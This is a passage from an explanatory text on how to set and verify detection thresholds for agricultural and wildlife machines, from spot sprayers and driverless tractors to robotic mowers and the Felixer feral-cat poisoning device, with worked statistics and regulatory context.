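At 40% recall, a plant missed in the first season leads to about four sick plants after five seasons, while one missed in the fifth leads to two. Late misses do less harm because fewer healthy plants remain to infect, which also eventually slows the spread.

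By the same reasoning, the threshold should be lowest in the first weeks of the season and rise later, because a sick plant removed before the aphids arrive infects nothing, while one removed afterward may already have spread the virus. This requires a detector that works on young plants. Van Vilsteren and colleagues' tulip model had particular trouble with young plants, but potato detectors have done better early on. In an earlier Dutch project that Kamp and colleagues describe, the accuracy for virus-infected plants was 55% to 63% early in the selection season and 34% later, when the leaves had begun to deteriorate.

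As with weeds, the low base rate in a nearly clean field is a reason to raise the threshold, but each miss also does more harm there, which is a reason to lower it. A grower needs to estimate both effects before changing the setting.

Certification adds another cost. From 2009 to 2016, viruses and bacterial diseases caused an average of 14.5% of Dutch seed potato lots to be downgraded and 2.3% to be rejected, at a loss of almost €20 million a year. As with loads of strawberries, one more sick plant costs most in a lot that is close to the limit. Growers asked Kamp and colleagues for a threshold they could set for each field by seed grade, which would let them allow for this.

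### Thornapple among the beans

Sometimes a miss harms the consumer. Thornapple is a poisonous weed that can grow among beans or spinach, and a harvester can collect it along with the crop. A single plant could poison someone, but a farmer who counts only lost yield would ignore a handful in a hectare.

Suppose a hectare holds 300,000 bean plants and five thornapples, and a robot flags 95% of the thornapples and 0.1% of the beans (all invented figures). It raises about 300 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are right. Checking every alarm at 30 seconds each takes about two and a half hours and costs just over €80 at the Dutch labor rate. A very low share of correct alarms is acceptable here because that cost is small compared with the benefit of keeping poisonous thornapples out of the harvest.

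The misses are more worrying, because the robot has only a 0.95⁵, or 77%, chance of finding all five thornapples, so nearly one such field in four would go to harvest with at least one still standing. To have a 99% chance of finding all five in one pass, it would need a 99.8% chance of finding each plant. A second, independent pass would raise the chance of finding all five to almost 99%. But both passes may miss the same hidden plants, so the second should use a different camera angle or take place after the weed has grown above the crop.

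## Protecting people and wildlife around working machines

A driverless tractor has to stop for anyone in its path. A false positive from its obstacle detector causes a needless stop, while a false negative may kill someone. Crop prices can't determine how many needless stops are worth accepting to prevent one death.

When a person could be killed, the threshold formula gives a threshold too low to use. Suppose a needless stop costs $5 of machine time. US agencies that weigh the costs of safety rules commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million. At $10 million, the tractor should stop whenever the chance of killing someone is above one in two million. Nobody can check whether a detector's scores are accurate at that level, because only about one in two million detections at that score would be a real person.

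The formula also adds up costs that fall on different people. A higher threshold saves the farmer time, but a worker in the field bears the risk and may never have agreed to it. The agencies' figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk, which is different from a price at which someone else may endanger them.

### Safety first, then productivity

Designers therefore usually set a minimum level of safety, then look for the design that meets it with the fewest needless stops. This minimum caps misses, as the earlier limits for fires and weeds do, but far more strictly. Like any cap, it implies how many needless stops are worth accepting to avoid a miss, but whoever sets it makes that judgment before the work starts, which is better than leaving it to an operator who is behind schedule.

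A minimum detection rate can only be as strict as testing can verify. If a tractor stops for a dummy in all of 3,000 trials, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a miss. Tests with a dummy standing on bare soil are also poor predictors of how reliably the tractor will detect a worker crouching in tall corn.

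Needless stops can far outnumber necessary ones because people are rarely in the way. Suppose a tractor's cameras take ten images a second over a ten-hour day, and the detector wrongly reports an obstacle in one image per 100,000. The tractor will stop needlessly three or four times a day. If a person steps into its path once every 50 days, it will make about 180 needless stops for each necessary one. An operator who has to drive out to the field each time will be tempted to switch the detector off or go back to an ordinary tractor.

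Needless stops can make a detector less protective by leading operators to switch it off. Suppose one detector recognizes 99.9% of people, but operators switch it off for 5% of working hours because of its needless stops. Another recognizes 99% and stays on. If people are equally likely to appear at any hour, the first detects 94.9% of them and the second 99%. A manufacturer can make the detector harder to bypass, but cutting needless stops also removes the reason for bypassing it.

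Driving more slowly helps with both errors. A machine traveling at speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration a, needs a stopping distance of

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

With a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 3 meters per second squared, a tractor needs 6.7 meters to stop from 5 meters per second (11 miles per hour), but only 2.3 meters from half that speed. The slower tractor therefore does not have to brake for uncertain detections in the distance and can classify them when they are closer and easier to recognize.

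A second type of sensor also helps if it fails in different conditions. A camera that misses 1% of people and a laser scanner that misses 2% would together miss 0.02% if their errors were independent. If tall crop hides one person in 200 from both, they would miss about 0.5%. Letting either sensor stop the tractor also causes more needless stops. One compromise is to slow down for a doubtful detection and stop only if it persists or the detected object comes within stopping distance.

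Remote review shortens needless stops but doesn't prevent them. The tractor stops automatically, and a remote reviewer checks its camera images before letting it continue. If the connection fails, the tractor should stay stopped. The weak point is the reviewer, who may develop alarm fatigue after many harmless restarts or be unable to see someone beside a wheel.

### What the rules require

The main international standard for such machines is ISO 18497, reissued in several parts in 2024. Part 2, *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (ISO, 2024), gives design principles for obstacle protection and guidance on what manufacturers should tell users about the remaining risks. It is meant to help others write more specific requirements, so a buyer still has to ask which obstacles a manufacturer tested, at what speed and in what crop. Following the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract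 requires it.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 requires an autonomous mobile machine to work in an enclosed, protected zone, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other hazardous obstacles, or both. Where relevant, a supervisor must also be able to stop the machine remotely. The regulation is scheduled to apply from January 20, 2027, so the older Machinery Directive still governs new machines in late 2026. Tractors mostly fall under separate type-approval rules.

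California's rule, which dates from the 1970s, requires self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls." In 2022, the state's safety standards board rejected Monarch Tractor's request for an exception by one vote, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *Monarch Tractor's Petition for Updated Autonomous Tractor Regulations Denied*. Monarch continued to gather data under a temporary experimental permit.

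Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, later clarified that driverless machines may work where no workers are in the danger zone. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* describes this as essentially limiting the machines to empty fields. This approach doesn't depend on a detector recognizing nearly everyone, but someone has to make sure the field is empty.

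An advisory committee discussed the rule for two days in May 2025. AgInfo's *California Farmers Push for Green Light on Autonomous Tractors* reported that the board was expected to publish possible next steps. The operator requirement remains in place. The Mendocino Voice reports that Mendocino County keeps no inventory of autonomous farm equipment and that a local official could identify only one deployment with confidence. Without a count of machines and hours worked, a county can't calculate an accident rate.

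Labor groups oppose relaxing the rule. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* replies that fewer workers in the field would mean less heat illness and fewer injuries. That is a reasonable argument for comparing a driverless tractor with the work it replaces, but a minimum standard is still needed because the workers who remain near the machine may not be the ones who benefit.

### Robotic mowers and hedgehogs

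The European regulation's detection requirement covers people and domestic animals, but not hedgehogs. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (2021), the biologist Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues ran 18 models of robotic lawn mower into dead hedgehogs and sorted the damage into six categories. They tested each mower 12 times, using carcasses from four weight classes in three positions. WildCRU, a conservation research unit at Oxford, says the carcasses came from rehabilitation centers that had been unable to save the animals.

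Every mower had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, and none detected dependent young weighing less than 200 grams. Some models caused extensive damage, while others consistently caused none. The researchers used the highest cutting setting to protect the test lawn, so the results may understate the harm on a lawn cut shorter.

Twelve tests are too few to declare a mower safe. Even if all 12 had been independent trials on similar animals, a mower with a perfect record could still injure up to about 22% of the hedgehogs it hit.

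The evidence on which mower features protect hedgehogs is mixed. Hedgehog Street, a British conservation campaign, reports that front-wheel drive, pivoting blades and skid plates made mowers less harmful in the 2021 study. Later collision tests found no effect from the technical features examined or from the animal's position. They also found that taller hedgehogs were less likely to be injured, and that frozen and thawed carcasses gave similar results. A test of the particular model is therefore a better guide for buyers than its features.

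The University of Oxford's *Researchers develop hedgehog safety test for robotic lawnmowers* describes a proposed standard test that came out of those later tests. Rasmussen also wants a hedgehog crash-test dummy and a label for safer models, according to the British Hedgehog Preservation Society's *New research*. A dummy would make tests easier to repeat, but there should also be one the size of a young hedgehog, since the mowers failed to detect young hedgehogs.

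If a mower detects hedgehogs only by hitting them, changing a threshold can't protect them, but mowing only by day can, because hedgehogs are mostly active at night. The Society advises against using robotic mowers from dusk to dawn, and several German cities, including Cologne, have banned robotic mowing at night. A ban barely inconveniences most owners, since the mower can do the same work by day.

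### Firing poison at feral cats

Some machines are built to kill animals. The Felixer, an Australian device, stands beside a track and squirts poisonous gel onto the fur of passing feral cats, which swallow it when they groom. It makes a false positive error when it fires at another animal, and a false negative error when it lets a feral cat pass unharmed.

Older Felixer models recognize a cat with four laser beams. *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?* (Rickards, Read and colleagues, 2022) explains that an animal must break the two middle beams at about the same distance, without breaking the top beam, which would mean it was too tall, or blocking the bottom beam for longer than a walking cat's legs would. Its speed must also match a cat's. Newer models add a camera and image-recognition software.

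Pedler, Read and colleagues (2024), in *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps*, ran up to nine devices over 30 months in the Australian desert. The devices recorded 17,425 passes by animals and objects, including 1,144 by cats. They fired at 292 cats, one fox, nine kangaroos, one bilby (a rare marsupial) and one tumbleweed. The results depended on the setting:

| Setting | Share of cat passes fired at | Share of kangaroo passes fired at |
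|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 20–23% | 0.41% |
| Standard | 40–43% | 2.25% |
| Image recognition | 44% | None |

The park service allowed only the conservative setting for the first 24 months. If equal numbers of cats and kangaroos pass, switching the device from conservative to standard makes it fire at about 11 more cats for each additional kangaroo. A 25-kilogram red kangaroo would have to swallow ten doses to have an even chance of dying, so the conservative setting missed many cats while giving kangaroos little extra protection. It made more sense for bilbies, which would face the same risk from one and a half doses. The device hit one bilby, while on the standard setting and after staff had smoothed the ground in front of it to look for tracks.

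Image recognition looks better than either laser setting, but it ran for only 601 device-nights. At the trial's average rate, roughly 150 kangaroos would have passed in that time, and the conservative setting would have fired at fewer than one of them. The result is good evidence that image recognition improves on the standard setting, but not on the conservative one.

The overall 99.93% accuracy on non-targets is less informative because it includes mice, vehicles and blowing debris that look nothing like a cat. In Tasmania, Rickards and colleagues ran the devices without poison and recorded 4,376 animal passes. The devices classified 48% of cats as targets, but also 23% of Tasmanian devils, an endangered marsupial about the size and shape of a cat. They classified only one of 507 spotted-tailed quolls and none of 154 eastern quolls as targets; quolls differ more from cats in build and gait.

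The harm from a wrong shot also varies by species. One dose contains 8 milligrams of poison, which has an even chance of killing a 1.9-kilogram devil, a 5.3-kilogram wombat or a 28-kilogram eastern grey kangaroo, based on the lethal doses that Rickards and colleagues cite. Most independent devils are too heavy to die from one dose, but they could still become ill. An animal that passes several devices could also receive more than one dose. A setting that is safe around red kangaroos may not be safe around eastern greys.

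In the desert, the devices fired at nine cats with tracking collars, and six died. In 18 other cases, staff had not loaded enough cartridges, so the device made a loud noise but released nothing. After one of these empty shots, a collared cat lived near the devices for another nine months, but none of them photographed it again. An empty shot may therefore be worse than no shot, because it can teach the cat to avoid the devices.

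Cats were still less active where the devices operated, with 19 detections per 100 camera-nights against 46 in a neighboring area. The comparison covered only one area of each kind, so other differences between them could explain part of this. The cost per cat was similar to that of hiring a professional shooter. John Read, who co-wrote both studies, heads the company that develops the Felixer.

### Who approves the killing

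People approve the use of a Felixer in advance rather than shot by shot, because there is no time to ask them before it fires. In one case, a software delay of 60 milliseconds was enough for the gel to miss. In New South Wales, NSW EPA's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge) Order 2022* (2022) requires users to have training and the landholder's written consent, and an authorized officer must assess the risks at the site. Users must also put up signs and give landholders within a kilometer 72 hours' notice.

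Feral Cat and Fox's *Feral cat management tool*, an Australian guide, also requires operators to test the device at each site by running it for at least two weeks taking only photographs. They must not load poison if it wrongly selects more than 0.5% of non-target animals. NRM South's *Feral Cat Control Update* (2023) reports that a four-month trial before a 2023 deployment on Tasmania's Bruny Island recorded more than 1,700 non-target animals and no wrong selections. That is enough to be confident that the overall rate of wrong selections was below 0.2%. Once the devices were deployed, staff would switch off any that selected the wrong animal.

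Like the overall cap on missed fires, this limit can hide a high error rate in one group. If devils make up 2% of the non-target animals passing a device, and it selects 23% of them, they add only 0.46 percentage points to the overall error rate, so the device could still pass the test. A separate limit for each vulnerable species would prevent this, but showing that the rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 passes by that species without an error. Two weeks of photographs will seldom record that many passes by a rare animal.

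Crown-of-thorns starfish move slowly enough for a person to check each one. They are native to Australia's Great Barrier Reef, but eat so much coral during outbreaks that divers kill them by injection. COTSbot, an underwater robot from Queensland University of Technology, recognizes the starfish in camera images and injects them with bile salts. In early trials, researchers on a boat checked every starfish the robot identified before approving the injection, according to Vision Systems Design's *Autonomous underwater vehicle designed to destroy harmful starfish successfully deployed* (2016). After that, they let it work alone while they monitored it. When its identification is uncertain, the robot photographs the object for a person to check later.

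COTSbot's developers aimed for no false positives. QUT's *Eliminating invasive reef species* gives the detection accuracy as 99.4%, which would not be enough by itself to meet that aim. If one in 1,000 objects the robot examined were a starfish, and it misjudged 0.6% of starfish and 0.6% of other objects, it would inject about six other objects for each starfish. A high threshold makes sense because a missed starfish can still be dealt with later. IEEE Spectrum's *Poison-Injecting Robot Submarine Assassinates Sea Stars to Save Coral Reefs* (2015) explains that the robots need only kill the majority, leaving the rest to divers and natural predators.

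A survey of the same starfish calls for the opposite priority, because a false detection harms nothing. *The CSIRO Crown-of-Thorn Starfish Detection Dataset* (2021) scores detectors with a measure called F2, which can be written as

F2 = 5 × TP / (5 × TP + 4 × FN + FP)

where TP, FN and FP are the numbers of true positives, false negatives and false positives. A missed starfish counts four times as much as a false detection. A detector with 90% recall and 60% precision scores 0.82, while one with those figures reversed scores 0.64. The first is better for a survey, but the second would be safer with a needle.

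### When both errors kill rare animals

Operators can't currently use Felixer cat-control devices on mainland Tasmania. Cradle Coast Authority's *Improving Felixer cat control technology for use in Tasmanian Devil habitat* describes a project, running from 2024 to 2026, to train the image recognition to avoid devils. Until the project succeeds, the restriction protects devils but also spares cats that hunt threatened animals such as the eastern quoll and the orange-bellied parrot. The Invasive Species Council, an Australian advocacy group, criticizes Victoria for prohibiting the devices even for research, and argues that wildlife will suffer if regulators demand too much.

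Both errors can be counted in animals, so they can be compared without putting a money value on either. Suppose devils pass a device five times as often as cats, and one in ten devils that it hits dies (both invented figures). For every 100 cat passes, using the Tasmanian selection rates, the device would fire at 48 cats and 116 devils. If two-thirds of the cats it hits die, as in the desert, it would kill 32 cats and about 12 devils. It would do more good than harm only if those 32 cats would otherwise have killed more than 12 animals, or about one for every three cats, whose loss matters as much as a devil's.

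Some cats exceed that easily. A single cat in New Zealand killed 15 of 20 pāteke, a rare duck, soon after conservationists released them in 2024, according to Oddity Central's *Nine Lives, the Legendary Feral Cat That Feasted on Endangered Birds* (2026). A cat on farmland with few rare animals may never kill one. The right threshold is therefore lower beside a release site than a few kilometers away, even for the same device and devils.

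Counting animals works less well when one species is closer to extinction than the other. Losing five animals a year is 0.05% of a population of 10,000 but 10% of a population of 50. Conservation managers should therefore limit expected deaths as a share of each population, and choose the setting that prevents the most deaths from cats within that limit. If the device can't kill a useful number of cats without exceeding the limit, the site needs a different method.

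Regulators sometimes accept harm to other animals. EPA (2024) approved spreading rat poison over all of Savana Island, despite some risk to other species, because removing the rats is critical to the recovery of an endangered boa. The case for poison is stronger on an island, where eradicating the pest can end the need for more. On mainland Tasmania, new cats would keep arriving, so the risk to devils would return every year.

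Alternatives to the Felixer can also kill the wrong animals. Pedler and colleagues report that birds at the desert site removed 57.5% of the poisoned meat baits laid for foxes and wild dogs, while the foxes and dogs took none. Replacing such baits with a Felixer could protect native animals even if it sometimes fired at one. A cage trap is safer for a Tasmanian devil, because whoever checks the trap can release the animal. But NRM South says the cats remaining around a protected seabird colony on Bruny Island had become too wary to enter cages.

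## Checking the machines once they are at work

When a spot sprayer opens a nozzle over clean soil, it wets the ground, uses herbicide and adds an entry to its log, so a farmer can look for false positives in the log. But the log shows a shut nozzle both when the sprayer misses a weed and when it passes over clean soil, so finding false negatives takes someone who knows where the weeds were.

Coleman, Macintyre and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating image-based fallow weed detection performance on Raphanus sativus and Avena sativa*, drove four low-cost cameras over six strips of Australian fallow. They had planted radishes and oats in the strips to stand in for weeds, and had counted the plants by hand. At 30 kilometers per hour, two of the cameras detected only 31% and 26% of the plants. Nearly everything those two cameras detected was a real plant, so a sprayer using either one would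 have logged mostly correct sprays and a large herbicide saving. The researchers could measure how many plants the cameras missed only because they had counted them beforehand.

Other machines need the same kind of check. Someone has to count the weeds, crop plants, ripe fruit or sick plants before the machine arrives.

### What an as-applied map shows

A sprayer's main record is its as-applied map. For their trials in Kansas and Illinois, Barnhart and colleagues built the maps from the sprayer's raw data. The machine saved about ten GPS points per square meter, each labeled TRUE if the nozzle was spraying or FALSE if it was not. The researchers laid a grid of 20-centimeter cells over the field and gave each cell the label of the nearest point. They multiplied the sprayed share of each plot by the price of a broadcast application.

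A map like this is better for measuring the total area sprayed than for checking whether a particular weed got any spray. The grid has 25 cells per square meter, and at least 15 of them take their label from a point outside the cell. The nozzles were 25.4 centimeters apart, so each nozzle's points were about 39 centimeters apart along the direction of travel. A burst shorter than that can fall between two points and be missing from the map, or coincide with a point and appear longer than it was. Over a whole plot, these errors should roughly cancel.

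The map also records what the nozzles did, not where wind and wide spray fans carried the herbicide. If the label comes from the command sent to the valve rather than from a flow sensor, a blocked nozzle will still appear as TRUE.

Barnhart and colleagues did not check their maps on the ground, but a farmer can roughly check a map against the amount of spray used from the tank. If the map shows 30% of a 10-hectare field as sprayed, the sprayer should have used about 420 liters at the trial's spot-spraying rate of 140 liters per hectare. If it has used 500, either the map understates the sprayed area or the nozzles deliver too much. To check positions, the farmer can pin white cards to the ground at known points, add dye to the tank and compare the stained cards with the map.

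An error in the software that decoded the sprayer's data destroyed the 2022 records of the application at planting, so the researchers could not calculate that season's full herbicide costs. A farmer who pays a fee based on the map should export the file and open it on the day of spraying, while a tank reading is still available to compare it with.

### Marking weeds before the sprayer comes

No record from the sprayer can replace a check in the field. The available checks differ mainly in how soon they give an answer:

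| Check | When the result is ready | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dye on marked weeds | The same day | Whether spray reached each weed |
| Untreated and broadcast strips | Two to six weeks later | How many weeds spot spraying leaves compared with broadcast |
| Escapes | At harvest | Weeds that survived the whole season's program |
| Soil samples | Months after sampling, with years between samples | Growth or decline of the seedbank |

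The dye test is the most useful for choosing a sensitivity setting because it can be finished before the farmer sprays the rest of the field. Avent and colleagues used a method that is simple enough to copy. They marked the weeds in a 3.3-meter length of one furrow, then moved on to the next length if they had found fewer than ten. They kept to the center furrow to avoid wheel tracks and angled the stakes out of the camera's view.

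Checking every weed in fixed lengths of row matters because people who choose which weeds to check tend to choose large ones in the open. The camera detects those most easily, so the measured hit rate will be too high. The driver should keep to the usual speed and boom height for the same reason.

The tester can measure false positives in the same pass. Before spraying, the tester marks some places without weeds, including bare soil and crop plants, and afterward counts how many have dye on them. The dye trial did not include this step.

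If the sprayer saves its images, a person can do part of the check indoors. They can look at a random sample of the images that triggered a nozzle and count how many contain a weed. Misses take much longer to find. If 2% of the unsprayed images contain a weed, someone has to look through 500 to find about ten, and will still not see a weed that is under a leaf.

### How many weeds to mark

If a sprayer hits every marked weed, its true miss rate could still be above zero. With a miss rate of m, the chance of seeing no misses among n weeds is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

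(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3 / n

If a check of 30 weeds finds no misses, the miss rate is probably below 10%, but it would take about 300 weeds with no misses to show that the rate is probably below 1%.

Four species in the dye trial had too few misses for the researchers to model. Their counts show how little a small sample can rule out:

| Species | Missed | Observed miss rate | Highest plausible miss rate |
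|---|---|---|---|
| Common cocklebur | 0 of 52 | 0% | 5.6% |
| Carolina horsenettle | 1 of 41 | 2.4% | 11.1% |
| Honeyvine swallowwort | 3 of 65 | 4.6% | 11.5% |
| Sicklepod | 2 of 27 | 7.4% | 21.5% |

These counts combine different crops and settings, and seem to include broadcast plots, where a miss is unlikely. If only a quarter of the cockleburs, or 13 plants, stood in plots sprayed at the lowest sensitivity, the miss rate at that setting could be as high as 21%.

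Comparing two settings takes a different formula. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between hit rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of weeds to mark at each setting is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For small pigweeds, the dye trial's model predicts a hit rate of 91% at the highest sensitivity and 73% at medium. A tester needs 68 weeds per setting to tell those rates apart, and even that many can be hard to find in a fairly clean field. At Keiser in 2022, the plots averaged 1,500 weeds per hectare before the first in-crop pass and 270 before the second, so a tester would have had to search about 450 square meters per setting for the first pass and 2,500 for the second.

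The formula assumes that each weed's result is independent, but weeds in one plot share the same light, soil and stretch of boom. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying n by 1 + (k − 1) × ρ, where k is the number of weeds per plot and ρ measures how alike their results are. With ten weeds per plot and a ρ of 0.1 (an invented but modest figure), the required sample rises from 68 weeds to 129. It is therefore better to spread the marked weeds over many plots than to cluster them in one.

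### Strips, escapes and soil samples

Dye shows whether spray reached a weed but not whether the weed died. To find that out, a farmer can leave one strip unsprayed, broadcast the strip beside it and spot-spray a third. If U, B and S are the numbers of weeds later standing in the untreated, broadcast and spot-sprayed strips, the share of weeds that the spot sprayer hit is

(U − S) / (U − B)

Suppose the untreated strip has 200 weeds, the broadcast strip 10 and the spot-sprayed strip 34. The spot sprayer then hit about (200 − 34) / (200 − 10), or 87%, of the weeds. Seedlings that emerged after spraying do not affect the result as long as equal numbers came up in each strip, because the subtractions remove them. The numbers would differ if the tank also contained a residual herbicide, which would reduce new seedlings most where the most ground was sprayed.

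The calculation also assumes that the strips started with equal numbers of weeds. Weeds grow in patches, so the farmer should repeat the set of strips in several parts of the field and count the weeds before spraying as well as after. The untreated strips need mowing or hand weeding before the weeds in them set seed.

Escapes are easy to count at harvest, since Palmer amaranth usually stands above the soybean by then. The count comes too late to change that season's spraying, but it can help in choosing a setting for the next. In the three-year trial, Avent and colleagues counted escapes over the whole of each plot. The trial's averages work out to about 14 plants in a broadcast plot and 71 in a plot sprayed at the lowest sensitivity. A farmer who kept one broadcast strip for comparison would easily see a difference that large. Without the strip, the farmer could not tell whether the escapes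 came from the sprayer, a weak herbicide or late rain.

Soil samples are much less practical. The 20 cores from each Keiser plot covered 0.2 of its 516 square meters, and the researchers grew seedlings from only two kilograms of the mixed soil. If a liter of that soil weighed 1.3 kilograms, those two kilograms were about a tenth of the soil collected, and each seedling represented about 49 per square meter in the field. The broadcast plots' starting figure of 780 per square meter would then be about 16 seedlings per tray, and chance alone could easily make that 8 or 24.

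Averaging six plots per treatment made the figures usable for research, but a farmer would learn little from sampling one field once. The four rounds of growing and freezing also took almost half a year. For most farms, counting escapes every autumn is a better use of the time.

### When an update changes the machine

A hit rate measured in June may no longer apply in July if the manufacturer has changed the software. AgTechNavigator's *John Deere's See & Spray saves farmers more than 31m gallons* (2025) reported that Deere was preparing new features and software updates for the 2026 season. An update can replace the detection model, change the threshold that a setting such as "medium" stands for, or do both, without changing the setting shown on the display.

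The field evidence on updates is hard to interpret. Barnhart and colleagues received new software between their two seasons and credit it with bringing the Efficacy setting closer to broadcast spraying in 2023. But they also drove faster that year and raised the spray pressure. The soybean had moved to a less weedy field, and in the corn the sprayer sometimes fell back to broadcast, either of which could have narrowed the gap without any improvement in detection. At Keiser, the share of weeds missed did not differ significantly between years, although Deere's detection model changed each year. With six plots per treatment, that trial could have been too small to detect a moderate change.

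Large changes are easy to catch. Suppose a sprayer has a well-established hit rate of 91%, and after an update the farmer marks 68 weeds and plans to reject the new version if it misses 11 or more. If the hit rate hasn't changed, the farmer has only a 4% chance of rejecting the update by mistake. If it has fallen to 73%, the farmer has only about a 1% chance of accepting the update. Weeds that are smaller than in the earlier test would also lower the hit rate, so the farmer should record their size or, better, run both versions on neighboring strips on the same day.

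A farmer cannot detect the effect of a small change in threshold. According to the dye trial's model, raising the threshold used at the highest setting from 0.4 to 0.5 would lower the hit rate for a small pigweed from 91% to 87%. To confirm that drop in the field, a farmer would need to mark over 800 weeds at each threshold. Manufacturers know when they have moved a threshold, so they should announce the change.

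Manufacturers can also test an update by running the old and new versions on the same stored images and having people check only the places where the results differ. For example, the results might differ on 150 of 10,000 patches. If people find 60 weeds there that only the old version would have sprayed and 20 that only the new one would have, the new version misses 40 more weeds than the old one. This method takes far less labeling than a fresh test, but it can't reveal weeds that both versions miss.

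To compare later tests with earlier ones, the farm needs a record of what it tested, including the software version, sensitivity setting, nozzles, boom height and speed. On See & Spray, the record should also include the buffer setting, which controls how many nozzles open around a weed and for how long. Before buying, a farmer should ask whether the manufacturer allows a return to the previous software version, and for how long. If it doesn't, a farmer with a bad update can only raise the sensitivity and test again, or broadcast until the next update. Updates that aren't urgent should wait until the season's spraying is over.

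Avent and colleagues suggest a more informative display, on which the operator enters the size of the weeds and the machine sets a threshold that gives more than a 90% chance of hitting them. Under the 2022 model, the threshold would be about 0.43 for a pigweed 2.5 centimeters tall and wide between soybean rows, and about 0.54 for one twice that size. The manufacturer would need new field data for each detection model, or the 90% figure would soon be wrong.

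### New weeds and new conditions

Even if the software stays the same, the machine may encounter plants that were not in its training images. For example, a detection model from the western United States missed a species of ragweed that grows in the East. This problem, called distribution shift, may not show up in an overall hit rate.

Suppose ragweed makes up 10% of the weeds in a field, and the sprayer hits 91% of the other weeds but no ragweed. Its overall hit rate is then 82%. Telling 82% from 91% takes over 200 marked weeds for each rate, but ten marked ragweeds are enough to reveal the problem, because the sprayer misses them all. A farmer using a machine in a new region should therefore check about ten plants of each common species before measuring the overall rate.

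Ordinary working conditions can cause the same kind of failure. All four cameras in the Australian test detected fewer plants as speed rose, and all were worse at detecting oats than radishes. The best one still detected 86% at 30 kilometers per hour, although technical faults limited its data. With another, recall on radishes fell by about 1.1 percentage points for each extra kilometer per hour, so a driver who sped up by 5 kilometers per hour to finish before rain would miss five or six more radishes in every hundred. These cameras detected plants only by their green color and ran on cheap computers, so the figures don't apply to a commercial sprayer. But for any machine, a test at one speed is weak evidence of how it will perform at another.

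### Alarms from fleet data

A manufacturer that collects data from thousands of sprayers can spot problems that no single farmer would notice. The simplest figure to watch is the share of ground sprayed, but it varies so much between fields that one unusual result means little. In Deere's records, half of the soybean fields fell between 25% and 66%, which implies a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points if the values follow a bell curve. The average of 25 fields would still vary by about 6 points by chance, so one farm might need a whole season to notice a 12-point drop. Across 2,500 fields, chance variation falls to 0.6 points, so even a 2-point drop would be noticeable.

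A drop in spraying can mean fewer weeds or more missed weeds, and both look like higher savings. An alarm should therefore lead to a dye test on a few of the affected farms. If the alarm changed the threshold automatically, the machines might start spraying more just because a dry spring had produced fewer weeds.

Comparing the cameras on one boom avoids part of this ambiguity. They cross the same field at the same time, so over many passes they should detect similar numbers of weeds. If one camera detects half as many as its neighbors, it is probably dirty, badly aligned or broken. This check misses faults that affect every camera equally, such as a model that doesn't recognize ragweed.

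### Independent test programs

Farm tests are hard to compare. Future Farming's *test weeding robots capable of removing majority of weeds* describes a test in which an observer, Kees Meesters, noted every weed in marked plots before two robots weeded them. The method was sound, but the robots worked in different crops under different procedures, so the results could not show which robot was better.

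France's ROSE Challenge tried to solve this problem. From 2018 to 2021, the national testing laboratory LNE and the agricultural research institute INRAE evaluated four teams' robots on the same four-hectare site. The robots had to remove weeds from a band 10 centimeters wide along rows of maize and beans. The organizers tested detection, the weeding tool and the complete robot separately (Regnier, Avrin and colleagues, 2021, *Validation de méthodologies d’évaluation de solutions de désherbage autonomes*).

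To test the tool, the testers put yellow discs around the weeds and blue ones around the crop plants, so that they could measure a robot's aim even if it recognized plants poorly. To test the complete robot, they removed the discs and counted weeds and crop plants before the run, after it and about three days later. Two people counted independently, and a third stepped in if their totals differed by more than 10%. The counting was slow. Barbosa's *Robotics and sensors at the Service of Ecophyto* mentions up to 4,700 ryegrass stems.

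For detection, annotators outlined the plants in 250 randomly chosen images, and the organizers calculated

error rate = (misses + false detections + 2 × confusions) / number of plants

A confusion is a weed identified as a crop plant or the reverse. The formula gives misses and false detections equal weight, which suits few real machines. Suppose one detector misses 20 weeds and makes 5 false detections among 100 plants, while another misses 5 and makes 20. Both have an error rate of 0.25. Using the earlier soybean costs of 20 cents per missed weed and 1 cent per needless spray, the first detector's errors cost $4.05 and the second's $1.20. The organizers also report precision and recall, so buyers can apply their own costs.

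The organizers could not repeat the same conditions each year, even though they heat-treated the soil to kill natural weeds, sowed their own weeds and protected the seed from birds and rabbits. The pandemic then delayed the 2020 evaluation from early summer to a cold October, which made its results harder to interpret. A mechanical weeder called BipBip won the challenge, according to *Challenge Rose-BipBip*, a page from LaBRI, one of the laboratories that led the project.

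ACRE, a European competition, extended the French tests to a second site, near Milan. *Quantitative Benchmarking in Agricultural Robotics* (Bertoglio, Fontana and colleagues, 2020) lists separate tests of single abilities, such as telling plants apart or driving along a row, and of whole jobs, such as weeding within the row. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, 10 teams took part in the first full campaign and 11 in 2023. Teams could also compete remotely on images alone. The 2023 remote contest supplied 700 labeled images for training and used 200 new ones for the final test (ACRE, 2023). Remote contests attract developers who have no robot, but they can't measure whether a tool reaches the weed.

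Manufacturers can also pay for a test outside the competitions. agrifoodTEF's *Qualification of Intelligent Weeding Technologies* offers two to four weeks on an indoor-style test bench at the French site, which simulates several crops and weeds and is available all year. Staff compare the type and position of each plant the machine identifies with the actual plants, and check whether the tool reached its target. The bench gives repeatable conditions, which the ROSE fields could not, but agrifoodTEF presents it as a step before field testing. The report goes to the manufacturer, so a farmer has to ask for it, and should check that it covers the software version now on sale.

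### What a savings guarantee covers

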